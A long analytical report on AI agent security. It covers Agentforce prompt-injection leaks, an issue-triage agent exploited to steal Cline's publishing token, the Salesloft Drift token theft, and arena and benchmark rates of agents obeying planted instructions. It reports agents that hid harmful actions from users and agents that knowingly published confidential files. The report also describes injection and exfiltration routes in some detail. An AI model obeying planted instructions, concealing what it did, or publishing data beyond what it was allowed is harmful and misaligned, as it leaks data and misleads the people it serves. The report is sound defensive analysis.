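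| August and September 2026, after SalesBleed | The gap in the address list, and unlabelled or unconfirmed Slack replies | The visitor's text in the agent's context, and the reach of its query tool |

The two items in the last cell had been there since the start. Poireault, Antipov and 三村 report no change to which records the agent could query, so the 2026 repair appears to have changed only what data could leave and what the agent could post. 三村, like Salesforce a year earlier, describes the address list as one layer of defence that does not prevent the injection itself.

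There is a reasonable case for first blocking the routes by which data leaves. Salesforce can correct its address filter for every customer at once, and hardly anyone loses a feature they wanted. Restricting what the query tool can read by default would break agents that customers had built to answer questions across the whole database. Salesforce can't tell which agents need that access, whereas a customer knows that its lead-handling agent doesn't need to read deal sizes. But this approach leaves the more lasting protection, limiting what agents can read, to companies that may not know they need it, and PipeLeak suggests that the default matters a great deal.

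The repairs also did not remove existing leads. A lead planted in July 2026 with instructions for the image route should no longer be able to send data out that way, but the agent will still read it, and it may still distort a summary or recommendation. Deleting the lead would help, but as with EchoLeak, shortening the agent's access would not help much. A blocked link could prompt the deletion, because a sales enquiry that makes an agent try to contact an unapproved address is suspicious. The company could set the lead aside and suspend the agent's query tool until someone had reviewed the lead. In SalesBleed, the employee was shown a reassuring notice instead.

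### How far the pattern extends

Zenity argues that the problem extends beyond Salesforce because any agent that reads records submitted by outsiders, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place".

Flaws in other products give this good support. Along with PipeLeak, Capsule disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, that let an attacker use text in a SharePoint form to have customer data emailed to them. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports both. Microsoft had patched its flaw in January 2026, but Capsule found that the patch did not fully prevent the leak. Aim Labs' Itay Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, described ForcedLeak to The Hacker News as a variant of that attack aimed at Salesforce. Zenity, in a post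 on how attack techniques resurface, traces the image route to a demonstration that researcher Johann Rehberger gave against a Bing agent in June 2023.

If anything, Zenity's description is too narrow. A company that stopped its agent from displaying links and images would no longer match Zenity's list, but PipeLeak needed neither and could still send the company's leads out by email. Willison's "lethal trifecta" fits the Salesforce cases better because it counts any way of sending data out. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* applies that test and finds all three conditions in Agentforce's documented default configuration. It also lists customer emails and the output of connected outside tools among the untrusted text that reaches the agent, so closing the web form would not keep all untrusted text out.

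Noma and Zenity both sell security for agents, so they gain when companies worry about agents. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its product. Their financial interest is little reason to doubt that the attacks worked, since Salesforce changed its software in response to each, but it is more reason to be cautious about how common the danger is. A demonstration needs to succeed only once, under conditions the researchers choose, so it can't show how often an agent in ordinary use would obey a planted lead.

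For a company that used Agentforce to process web leads before these repairs, the five answers would have been as follows.

| Question | Agentforce processing a Web-to-Lead record |
|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | The employee's request, for instructions; the lead, for what the visitor submitted; account records, for facts about existing customers |
| Untrusted inputs | Everything the visitor typed, including any part that staff later copied into other fields |
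| Acting identity | The employee, according to Antipov; the agent's own permissions, according to 三村 |
| Access duration | No reported limit; a planted lead could work for as long as it stayed in the database |
| Revocation conditions | None reported; in SalesBleed, even a notice of blocked content did not stop the leak |

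## Cline and Salesloft Drift: stolen credentials and late revocation

In the Copilot and Agentforce attacks, the assistant sent out data while an employee was using it, so giving it access for less time would have changed little. But a thief can use a stolen credential without the agent, from their own computer, days or months later, until it expires or somebody revokes it.

In February 2026 somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding tool. Six months earlier, thieves had used tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat agent, to copy data from many companies' Salesforce databases. Revoking the tokens sooner would have reduced the damage in both cases.

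### An agent that sorted bug reports

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as a code editor extension or a command-line program. Its source code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a public bug report or request. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added a separate agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort new issues and write first replies. GitHub started this agent on a temporary machine whenever someone opened an issue.

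In *Clinejection* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan explained how a stranger could use an issue to obtain the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. The agent would read instructions planted in the issue and run a program for the stranger. That program could tamper with a cache of reusable files that the project's automated jobs shared. One of those jobs built and published a test version of Cline every night. Once it loaded and ran the tampered files, they could copy its publishing tokens.

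The agent's account had narrow permissions. It could read the repository and write on issues, and Willison (2026) points out in a note of 6 March that it had no access to the publishing secrets. A review of that account alone would have missed that the agent could also run commands, and that the cache connected it to a nightly job with much more authority. The job contained no language model. It was an older kind of confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare, because it used its own authority on files that somebody else had chosen.

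The tokens also gave more access than a nightly test build needed. Khan found that the two stores for Cline's editor extension tied each token to a publisher, while npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, tied it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and package names for its test and production versions, so a token from the nightly job could also publish a production version. The company had recently celebrated 5 million installations.

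Khan tested only the first stage, in his own copy of the repository, where the model ran the planted program in every attempt. The evidence that the thief took the same route is circumstantial. The nightly job failed several times between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested cache tampering, and Khan thinks the thief may have used a tool that Khan himself had published. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the thief used it. Willison treats the agent's role as settled, and Cline also presents the agent as the cause. They are probably right, since nobody has suggested another route.

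### Forty-seven days from report to revocation

The dates below come from Khan, Cline's *Post-mortem*, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a report for StepSecurity, a company that monitors software releases. Times are in US Pacific.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan writes three more times and receives only a ticket number |
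| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous writer tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials; Khan passes the warning on to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every earlier publishing token |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. | Somebody uses a stolen npm token to publish Cline 2.3.0 |
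| 17 February, 3:40 a.m. | StepSecurity's monitoring flags the release |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks 2.3.0 as a version not to install; it also revokes the stolen token that morning |

Cline's assurance of 11 February was wrong. Rotating a credential means issuing a new one and cancelling the old one, but Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They then checked npm's page of the organisation's tokens, which showed none, but that page did not list tokens of the exposed kind.

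This account is credible, partly because it makes Cline look bad: the company had to withdraw its own assurance, and it told Khan that it should have investigated his warning more carefully. The registry's records are also consistent with it. Likhith reports that version 2.3.0 came from a user account in the company's name, while earlier releases had come from an automated process on GitHub. If the token belonged to that account, this might also explain why the organisation's page did not list the token. The anonymous writer had also claimed to hold a working credential for OpenVSX, one of the extension stores. Cline says it had successfully replaced that credential on 9 February and found no unauthorised release there.

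Two other reassurances from Cline did not rule out an attack with a stolen token. On 11 February Cline told Khan that it had checked every release since December and found no unauthorised ones. That was true, but a thief could still use a stolen token later. Cline had also said that production releases needed a maintainer's approval. That approval was part of the release process on GitHub, and the token let its holder publish to npm from outside that process, so nobody had to approve version 2.3.0.

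Cline may no longer have needed the token. According to Likhith, earlier releases used OpenID Connect, a standard that lets npm accept short-lived proof that a particular GitHub job is running instead of a stored token. Cline says it began using only this method after the incident. Both statements can be true if Cline had already adopted the safer method but left the old token valid.

According to the anonymous writer, the thief had the token by 10 February at the latest. If it had expired after a day, it would have been useless on 17 February, even if Cline's staff had deleted the wrong token.

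### What the unauthorised release did

Likhith counts about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0 in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. The number of people affected could be lower, since automated systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly. Most of the concern about millions of users comes from the editor extensions, which were unaffected.

The only functional change in the release was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. Cline says OpenClaw is legitimate and poses no security risk. Likhith considers it dangerous because it has broad access to files and commands and keeps running in the background. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in older versions, but that flaw probably did not apply because the release fetched the latest version. Cline's judgement still seems too generous, because an agent with such broad access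 is a risk if the computer's owner doesn't know it is there.

Neither revoking the token nor updating Cline removed OpenClaw from these users' machines. It was a separate program that they had to find and remove themselves.

The thief could have published something much worse with the same token. In October 2026 attackers used a leaked master key for LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to call language models, to steal GitHub tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that they then published a package on PyPI, the Python counterpart of npm, and that the package stole credentials and installed a backdoor. Nobody had revoked the leaked master key in that case either.

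Cline has since removed its issue-sorting agents. It says that any future automation of this kind will only read and will not be able to run commands, and that the jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache. Staff must now test that an old credential has stopped working rather than rely on a management page. Khan had recommended the first two measures, along with separate names for test versions. Separate names would have limited a thief to a token for test builds, though they would not have prevented the theft.

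Customers could also have protected themselves by delaying updates. StepSecurity sells a check that stops a company's developers from adopting package versions less than two days old. It would have kept version 2.3.0 out of any company that used the check, but it also delays urgent security fixes by two days unless someone makes an exception.

### Drift's tokens and other companies' data

Salesloft sells software to sales teams. Its AI chat agent, Drift, connects to customers' other systems, such as Salesforce and email. Salesloft kept the tokens for those connections, and attackers stole them in 2025.

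The thieves used no prompt injection and did not need Drift's model, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would have made no difference. The incident therefore shows the effect of keeping long-lived credentials in one place, apart from any weakness in the model.

The Salesloft Drift breach began months before anyone outside Salesloft heard of it. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigated for Salesloft, found that the intruder had been in the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's statement that the intruder downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated jobs and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months* reports that the intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services and took the tokens.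 As of September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), nobody knew how the intruder first got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves exported large volumes of records, including accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. One query in the report was for up to 10,000 cases. A chat agent may well need to look up a visitor's company or record a new lead, but it is hard to see why it would need to export support cases in bulk. Stricter permissions would have reduced the loss even while the tokens were valid.

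The tokens used OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in another without knowing the user's password. An OAuth connection often has an access token, which opens the data and usually expires soon, and a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that the thieves took refresh tokens as well. A one-hour limit on the access token offers little protection when a thief has both, because the thief can keep renewing their access.

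Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were. The true number is probably between the two, because some of the 700 may not have been affected, and some affected companies may not have finished checking or may have chosen to say nothing. Even 22 is far more than a single planted sales lead could have reached, because it affects only the company that receives it.

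### A first revocation that missed some tokens

On 20 August Salesloft posted a notice about a security issue in Drift. The same day, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. According to Salesforce Ben, Salesloft indicated at the time that the campaign had not affected customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce.

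Eight days later Google found that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift, and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Cline's mistaken rotation also took eight days to come to light. In both cases the company had dealt promptly with the credentials it had in mind, then told outsiders that the danger was over or confined to one product.

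Salesforce later disabled its connection with Salesloft's other products, and Salesloft took Drift offline for a time. The Salesforce connection returned on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek. Salesloft afterwards reported that it had shortened sessions on its internal systems, cut privileges and improved its logging.

### Who had the warning, and who could act on it

The exposed token stopped working 47 days after Khan's report to Cline. Khan had warned that someone could steal the token, but did not report a theft. If Cline had fixed the flaw within four weeks of the report, the fix would have preceded the suspicious failures of 31 January. After 9 February the company had strong reason to treat its tokens as stolen, and on 10 February it received a warning that at least one still worked.

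The Drift case has no comparable early warning. Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens on the day it announced the problem, 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last. So far as the public dates show, the revocation prevented further theft with those tokens but did not interrupt any in progress. The email tokens were revoked 19 days after their first known use.

Cline could cancel its own npm token at any time, and the decision involved one company and one registry. Several parties could revoke Drift's tokens. Salesloft could revoke them for all its customers, Salesforce and Google could revoke them on their own platforms, and each customer could disconnect Drift from its own systems. When Workday, which makes software for personnel and finance departments, learned of the issue, it disconnected the app and invalidated Drift's tokens.

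A customer has to know about a theft before it can respond by revoking access. During the ten days of theft, the thieves used Drift's normal account, so a customer would have had to notice unusual behaviour by a trusted application. Google later advised companies to look for such behaviour in their Salesforce logs, which were unaffected even though the thieves had deleted records of their export jobs. Later notices did not reach every affected company. Elastic, a search software company, received no notification that it was affected but investigated anyway. It found that its Salesforce data was safe but that one of its email accounts had been exposed through Drift Email.

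Revocation also could not recover the data the thieves had copied, some of which could give them access to other systems. Larsen and colleagues judge that the campaign's main purpose was to steal credentials. The thieves searched the stolen records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud services and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers who want help with a broken connection sometimes paste the password into their support case, so Workday urged its own customers to replace any credentials they had shared with it that way.

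Those customers may never have used Drift. Their passwords had entered Workday's Salesforce database through a support case, and Salesloft held a token that could be used to read them. The passwords still worked after Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the token, and only the customers could change them. FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, similarly advised its member firms to disconnect Salesloft's integrations, replace any credentials that might have been exposed, and search support cases for sensitive information.

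### Leaked credentials that still work

Research suggests that Cline's leftover token was not unusual. Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports that GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 4,802 private keys for GitHub Apps in public code, and that 474 still worked. A GitHub App is an automated tool with its own identity and permissions on GitHub, and companies can use one to give a coding agent access to their code. The working keys belonged to 440 apps, of which 207 could change the contents of private repositories and 44 could administer a whole organisation.

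These keys work until someone deletes them, and anyone who holds one can obtain tokens that look the same as the app's own. More than half of the apps had only one installation, which suggests small internal tools that people set up and then forgot. One key leaked in 2020 and still works, and its project has had no maintainer for three years. Another key, for an app installed at about 300 organisations, leaked in January 2024, and the maintainer replaced it only after GitGuardian got in touch.

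Revoking leaked credentials can take time even after a direct warning. A key connected to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention leaked in April 2025. GitGuardian reported it through the health department's official channel on 4 September 2026, and the credentials no longer worked two weeks later, on 18 September. In a separate case that May, Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security found that a leaked administrator's key for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, still worked two days after the press had reported the leak.

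Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) gives a much larger count, which covers credentials of all kinds. Researchers searched a copy of 224 million public GitHub repositories and found 543,699 credentials that still worked when tested in late July 2026. Half of these had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009.

The 784-day figure covers only credentials that still worked when the researchers measured them, so it does not show how long a typical leaked credential keeps working. Ayrey's post gives better evidence of that, reporting that Truffle Security followed 10,000 leaked secrets for 31 days and found 74 percent still valid at the end. GitGuardian found a much lower share of working keys, about 10 percent, but many of its keys had leaked years earlier, which gave their owners more time to delete them. Truffle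 Security also reports that newer files contain more working credentials per million than older ones, and concludes that the problem is growing. Some of that rise must come from the method, because the owner of a credential leaked in 2014 has had 11 more years to cancel it than the owner of one leaked in 2025.

Both companies sell tools for finding leaked secrets, but their tests were simple, since a credential either logs in or it doesn't.

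Finding a leaked credential and revoking it are separate jobs, often done by separate organisations. GitHub blocks many uploads that contain a recognisable credential, and Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which the blocked types reach public code. But 51.8 percent of the working credentials were of types that GitHub does not block by default. GitHub also forwards some leaked tokens to the companies that issued them. It recommends treating these tokens as compromised but does not require the companies to revoke them. An issuer may hesitate because revoking a token without notice can shut down a customer's live service.

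Credentials that expire stop working without anyone deciding to revoke them. Website certificates, which prove a site's identity to a browser, carry an end date. GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to 140,000 certificates and found that about 2,600, or roughly 2 percent, were valid in September 2025. That is a fifth of the rate for GitHub App keys. The two groups differ in age and use, so expiry can't explain the whole gap, but most of those certificates would have stopped working even if their owners never learned of the leak.

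The five answers for the two incidents are as follows.

| Question | Cline's issue-sorting agent | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | The maintainers' instructions and the project's code | The customer's own records and settings; these played no part in the theft |
| Untrusted inputs | Any issue that a GitHub user opened | Messages from people chatting with Drift; these also played no part |
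| Acting identity | A GitHub account with narrow permissions, then the publishing tokens of the nightly job | Drift's own account in each customer's systems, which the thieves used directly |
| Access duration | No reported expiry; the npm token worked until 17 February 2026, 47 days after Khan's report | No reported expiry; the Salesforce tokens worked until 20 August 2025 and the email tokens until about 28 August |
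| Revocation conditions | Public disclosure prompted a rotation that missed the npm token; the unauthorised release prompted its actual revocation | Salesloft's discovery of the problem ended the Salesforce access; Google's later finding ended the email access |

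## The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena: how often agents obey planted instructions

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition, measured how often AI agents obey planted instructions. EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and SalesBleed prove that such instructions can work, but not how often. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers, and published the competition's results in March 2026.

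*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting instructions in material that agents would read. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

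### What counted as a success

Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and gave the participant one place to write, such as an email or the comment field of a product review. Gray Swan had already written the conversation up to that point. The agent then took one turn, in which it could call several tools. The scenarios covered three settings:

- In 18 tool-use scenarios, agents handled shopping, healthcare, finance, home automation and software tasks through connected tools. Attacks succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts.
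- In 15 coding scenarios, agents ran commands and changed files in software projects. The rate was 2.5 percent.
- In eight computer-use scenarios, agents worked from screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard. The rate was 3.1 percent.

The hypothetical retailer's support agent belongs in the tool-use group, where almost every model tested in all three settings obeyed planted instructions most often. The exceptions were Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which obeyed them more often in computer use. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding sessions, while many tool results in the other two settings were simulated. Dziemian and colleagues think this may explain the lower coding rate, because the models had probably seen similar material in safety training. If so, the other two rates may somewhat overstate the rates for real products.

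The harmful action always resembled the agent's proper work. In one scenario, a user asked an email assistant to check for urgent messages. A successful attack made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user saw a normal summary and had no reason to look further.

This concealment was part of the test in most scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply had kept the user from noticing. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program, so Dziemian's (2026) post for Gray Swan, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, slightly overstates the requirement by presenting concealment as a condition of every success.

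The headline rates understate how often agents obeyed, because they count only attempts that also met the concealment requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and met the requirement in about half of those. Opus 4.5 met it in about a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. These higher figures matter more to a company whose agent issues refunds overnight, because the money is gone whether or not the agent mentions the refund in its reply, and nobody may read the reply until morning.

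### How many attempts there were

The paper's introduction gives the number of attempts as "240K+", while its abstract gives 272,000 and its account of the data gives 271,588. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Removing duplicates can't account for it, since 271,588 is the total after Gray Swan removed them. The smaller number may be an earlier count that nobody updated, or it may leave out four pilot scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives "more than 250,000", which is consistent with the full count.

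The choice hardly affects the results. Across all models, 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of 271,588 attempts and 3.6 percent of 240,000.

The definition of an attempt matters more, because it could make the published rates slightly low. Every time a participant tried a text on an agent, it counted as an attempt. The participant could then look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit the attack for judging. Participants submitted 67,634 attacks, and 12.8 percent of those succeeded. The published rates use all attempts, which is the right choice for estimating how often a single try succeeds, but they count an attack that worked and was never submitted as a failure.

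### Differences between models

Attackers succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5. Uneven effort by attackers is unlikely to explain such a large difference, because Gray Swan hid the models' names and most models faced between 130 and 160 participants.

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Across all the models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation between science scores and attack success rates (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), which could easily be due to chance. Within Anthropic's Claude family, the more capable models did resist better, with attack success rates of 1.3 percent for Haiku 4.5,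 1.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability.

Anthropic, which had the most resistant model, proposed the competition and commented on its design and the paper. It had also used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, in its own evaluations. These ties probably don't explain the result, because participants couldn't tell which model was Anthropic's, and two government institutes and several of Anthropic's competitors were also involved.

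The competition made attacks easier than they usually are in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks and knew which action they had to make the agent take. A stranger filling in a company's web form would have to guess both. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off any separate filters they run around their models, and most models ran without extended reasoning.

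For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That claim is too strong because the rates average the attempts of beginners and experts, with the 50 most active participants accounting for about 88 percent of the activity. A skilled attacker could well do better than the average, even with less information. The Arena also didn't test attacks that develop over several turns, like ChatMate's live channel into a Copilot session.

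### From one attempt to many

A rate of 0.5 percent means that one attempt in 200 succeeded. An attacker who can submit another ticket after each failure has a much better chance overall. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Attempts | At 0.5 percent each | At 8.5 percent each |
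|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 6 | 3% | 41% |
| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | More than 99.9% |

An attacker reaches an even chance after 139 attempts at the lower rate and after eight at the higher one.

The 0.5 percent rate applies only to inputs that contain an attack. If six of the retailer's 6,000 monthly tickets contain planted instructions, the relevant row of the table is the one for six attempts. Dziemian warns that 0.5 percent is dangerous because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but most of those inputs may contain no attack. The warning is fair for a company that attracts a determined attacker, since one person can submit as many attempts as they like through a public form.

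The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers reuse what works, and the Arena's own data contradict the assumption. When Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks, the attacks worked at least half the time against the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten. A new attempt against Opus 4.5 had a 0.5 percent chance of success, but an attacker who already had a working text would probably need only two or three tries.

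The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and were retested on the other models succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Opus. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company that has a second model check the first one's work should not treat the two as independent, because the same text may mislead both.

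The chance of at least one success also depends on how much deployments differ. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. If they had spread their attempts evenly and the other 24 scenarios were truly safe, the success rate in the 13 vulnerable scenarios would be about 1.4 percent per attempt, and 100 attempts on any one of them would have a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Averaged over all 37 scenarios, the chance would be 27 percent rather than 39. A company doesn't know in advance which kind of deployment it has, so it can't learn much about its own agent's risk from the average.

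Defenders can also lower the odds of a successful attack by cutting off repeated attempts. If staff notice the third strange ticket and block the sender, the attacker may never make the hundredth attempt. But someone has to notice the attack, and the Arena mainly counted attacks that showed the user no sign of it.

### Newer models and tests

The Arena's models, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, now have several successors, and some improvement is clear. When Gray Swan ran its collection of successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16 percent worked, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

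Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 then called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. However, the same document reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. This matters to companies because an agent can be better at ignoring instructions planted in a document and still believe an employee who falsely says that a manager has approved something.

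OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent against direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13 percent against indirect attempts, which are planted in text the model reads (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If these scores are the share of attacks that the model resisted, about one in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with one in 35 indirect attacks.

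PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is the broadest comparison of recent models. PromptArmor, an AI security company, started from GDPval, a collection of professional work tasks, and added attacks based on ones it had found in real products. In one task, the agent had to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The intended harms were serious and included data theft and ransomware. The table compares an earlier and a later model from each of six developers, though the two are not always the same size or price.

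| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 22.4% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 7.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2, 10.0% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, 38.6% | Muse Wonder, 15.2% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 91.4% | Grok 4.7, 33.3% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 50.0% |

Newer models usually obeyed planted instructions less often, but Kimi K3.1 Pro obeyed them clearly more often than Kimi K3, so a company can't assume that an upgrade makes its agent safer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 2.4 percent. The order of the leading models is uncertain. PromptArmor gives a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.2 for Fable 5.2, and the two ranges overlap heavily.

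These rates, such as Fable 5.2's 10.0 percent, can't be compared directly with the Arena's, such as Opus 4.5's 0.5 percent. PromptArmor set out to assemble attacks that work on current models, and it advertises its high success rates, while the Arena counted every failed experiment by every participant. PromptArmor also labels its results "k=5", which usually means five tries at each test case. Rates for the same model can also differ between tests. Opus 5's rate was 10.0 percent on FrontierBreach, while The Decoder reported 2.0 percent on another test that allowed attackers 15 attempts.

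Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they report on, so they gain from low rates. Gray Swan sells attack testing and monitoring, and PromptArmor sells protection against AI risks, so both gain when companies worry. These interests can influence which attacks testers choose and which result they put in the headline. Comparisons between models within one test are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

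*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) sets out a test method, based on a study of 14 models, that uses adaptive attacks and isolates individual variables. Isolating variables addresses a weakness of the Arena, where the task, the tools and the attacker's skill all changed together.

Adaptation matters because a defence can do very well against a fixed set of old attacks and fail against an attacker who studies it first. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that adaptive attacks easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. In a milder example from the Arena, Meta's SecAlign 70B was among the open-weight models that were generally easier to attack than Claude or GPT, even though it is named after a training method designed to resist prompt injection.

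CAISI gives the same reason for holding competitions, where people can invent new attacks as models learn to resist the known ones. Gray Swan plans to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and models. A low rate reflects the attacks known at the time of the test, so it is a poor basis for a company to leave an agent with broad access for a year.

### What an attack rate leaves out

All these tests measure only how an agent treats untrusted input, which is one of the five questions. An Arena scenario has no real account, no credential that might still work a week later, and nobody who could revoke one. The Arena also counts every successful attack equally, so marking an email as read adds as much to the total as inserting a backdoor into a company's software.

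The incidents depended on factors the arena does not measure. Cline's loss depended on a token that still worked after the theft, and the Drift thieves did not need to trick a model.

The retailer's figures show how much these parts can outweigh the choice of model. A successful attack could cost up to $300,000 in refunds with the broad 30-day token, but only $50 with a token for one ticket. If every success caused the maximum loss, the expected loss from one planted ticket would be:

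| Model's rate per attempt | Token for one ticket | Broad 30-day token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | $0.25 | $1,500 |
| 8.5 percent | $4.25 | $25,500 |

Replacing the weakest Arena model with the strongest divides the expected loss by 17, while narrowing the token divides it by 6,000. The retailer would therefore be far safer with the weakest model and the narrow token than with the strongest model and the broad one, though it could make both improvements. The calculation leaves out the customer data that the broad token exposes.

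A model's resistance to planted instructions matters most where a company can't narrow an agent's access without losing the agent's benefit. Copilot, for example, is useful because it can search everything an employee can open. A company that keeps this feature depends more on the model's resistance, on controls over outgoing data, and on designs such as CaMeL and FIDES, which have been benchmarked separately.

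### Confidential data published without an attacker

Agents failed much more often in an experiment by the data security company Cyberhaven, making confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), which describes the experiment, mentions no attacker or planted instructions. The agents disclosed the material while doing the work they had been asked to do.

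Cyberhaven asked five models to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read internal documents, including board papers and customer data that Cyberhaven had marked confidential. Three open-weight models disclosed confidential information in 57 of their 60 runs, and in 16 of those runs they published entire files. The other two models disclosed confidential information in 30 of their 40 runs. The agents often identified the material as confidential during the task but still published it.

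The Arena's 8.5 percent and Cyberhaven's 87 percent measure different things, so they don't show that carelessness is about ten times as dangerous as attack. The Arena's figure is the share of deliberate attacks that succeeded. Cyberhaven's is a share of runs of one task, which required the agent to publish something and gave it access to confidential files. An agent that only answers questions from staff would have had no obvious way to fail this test.

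The simulated user also made failure more likely, because it told agents that asked for permission to use their own judgement. A real manager might have said no, but that could have prevented at most 18 of the 87 disclosures. In the other 69 runs, the agent had not raised the relevant material with the user. In 54 of the 87, it published before the user had replied.

This is a problem for any approval step that lets the agent decide when to ask and what to mention. Salesforce's confirmation for outgoing emails is stronger in this respect because the software requires it for every email. Even then, the person approving has to spot a confidential figure inside a newly written report. Cyberhaven found that agents disclosed extracted information as well as whole documents, so a control that only stops marked files from leaving would miss the extracted information.

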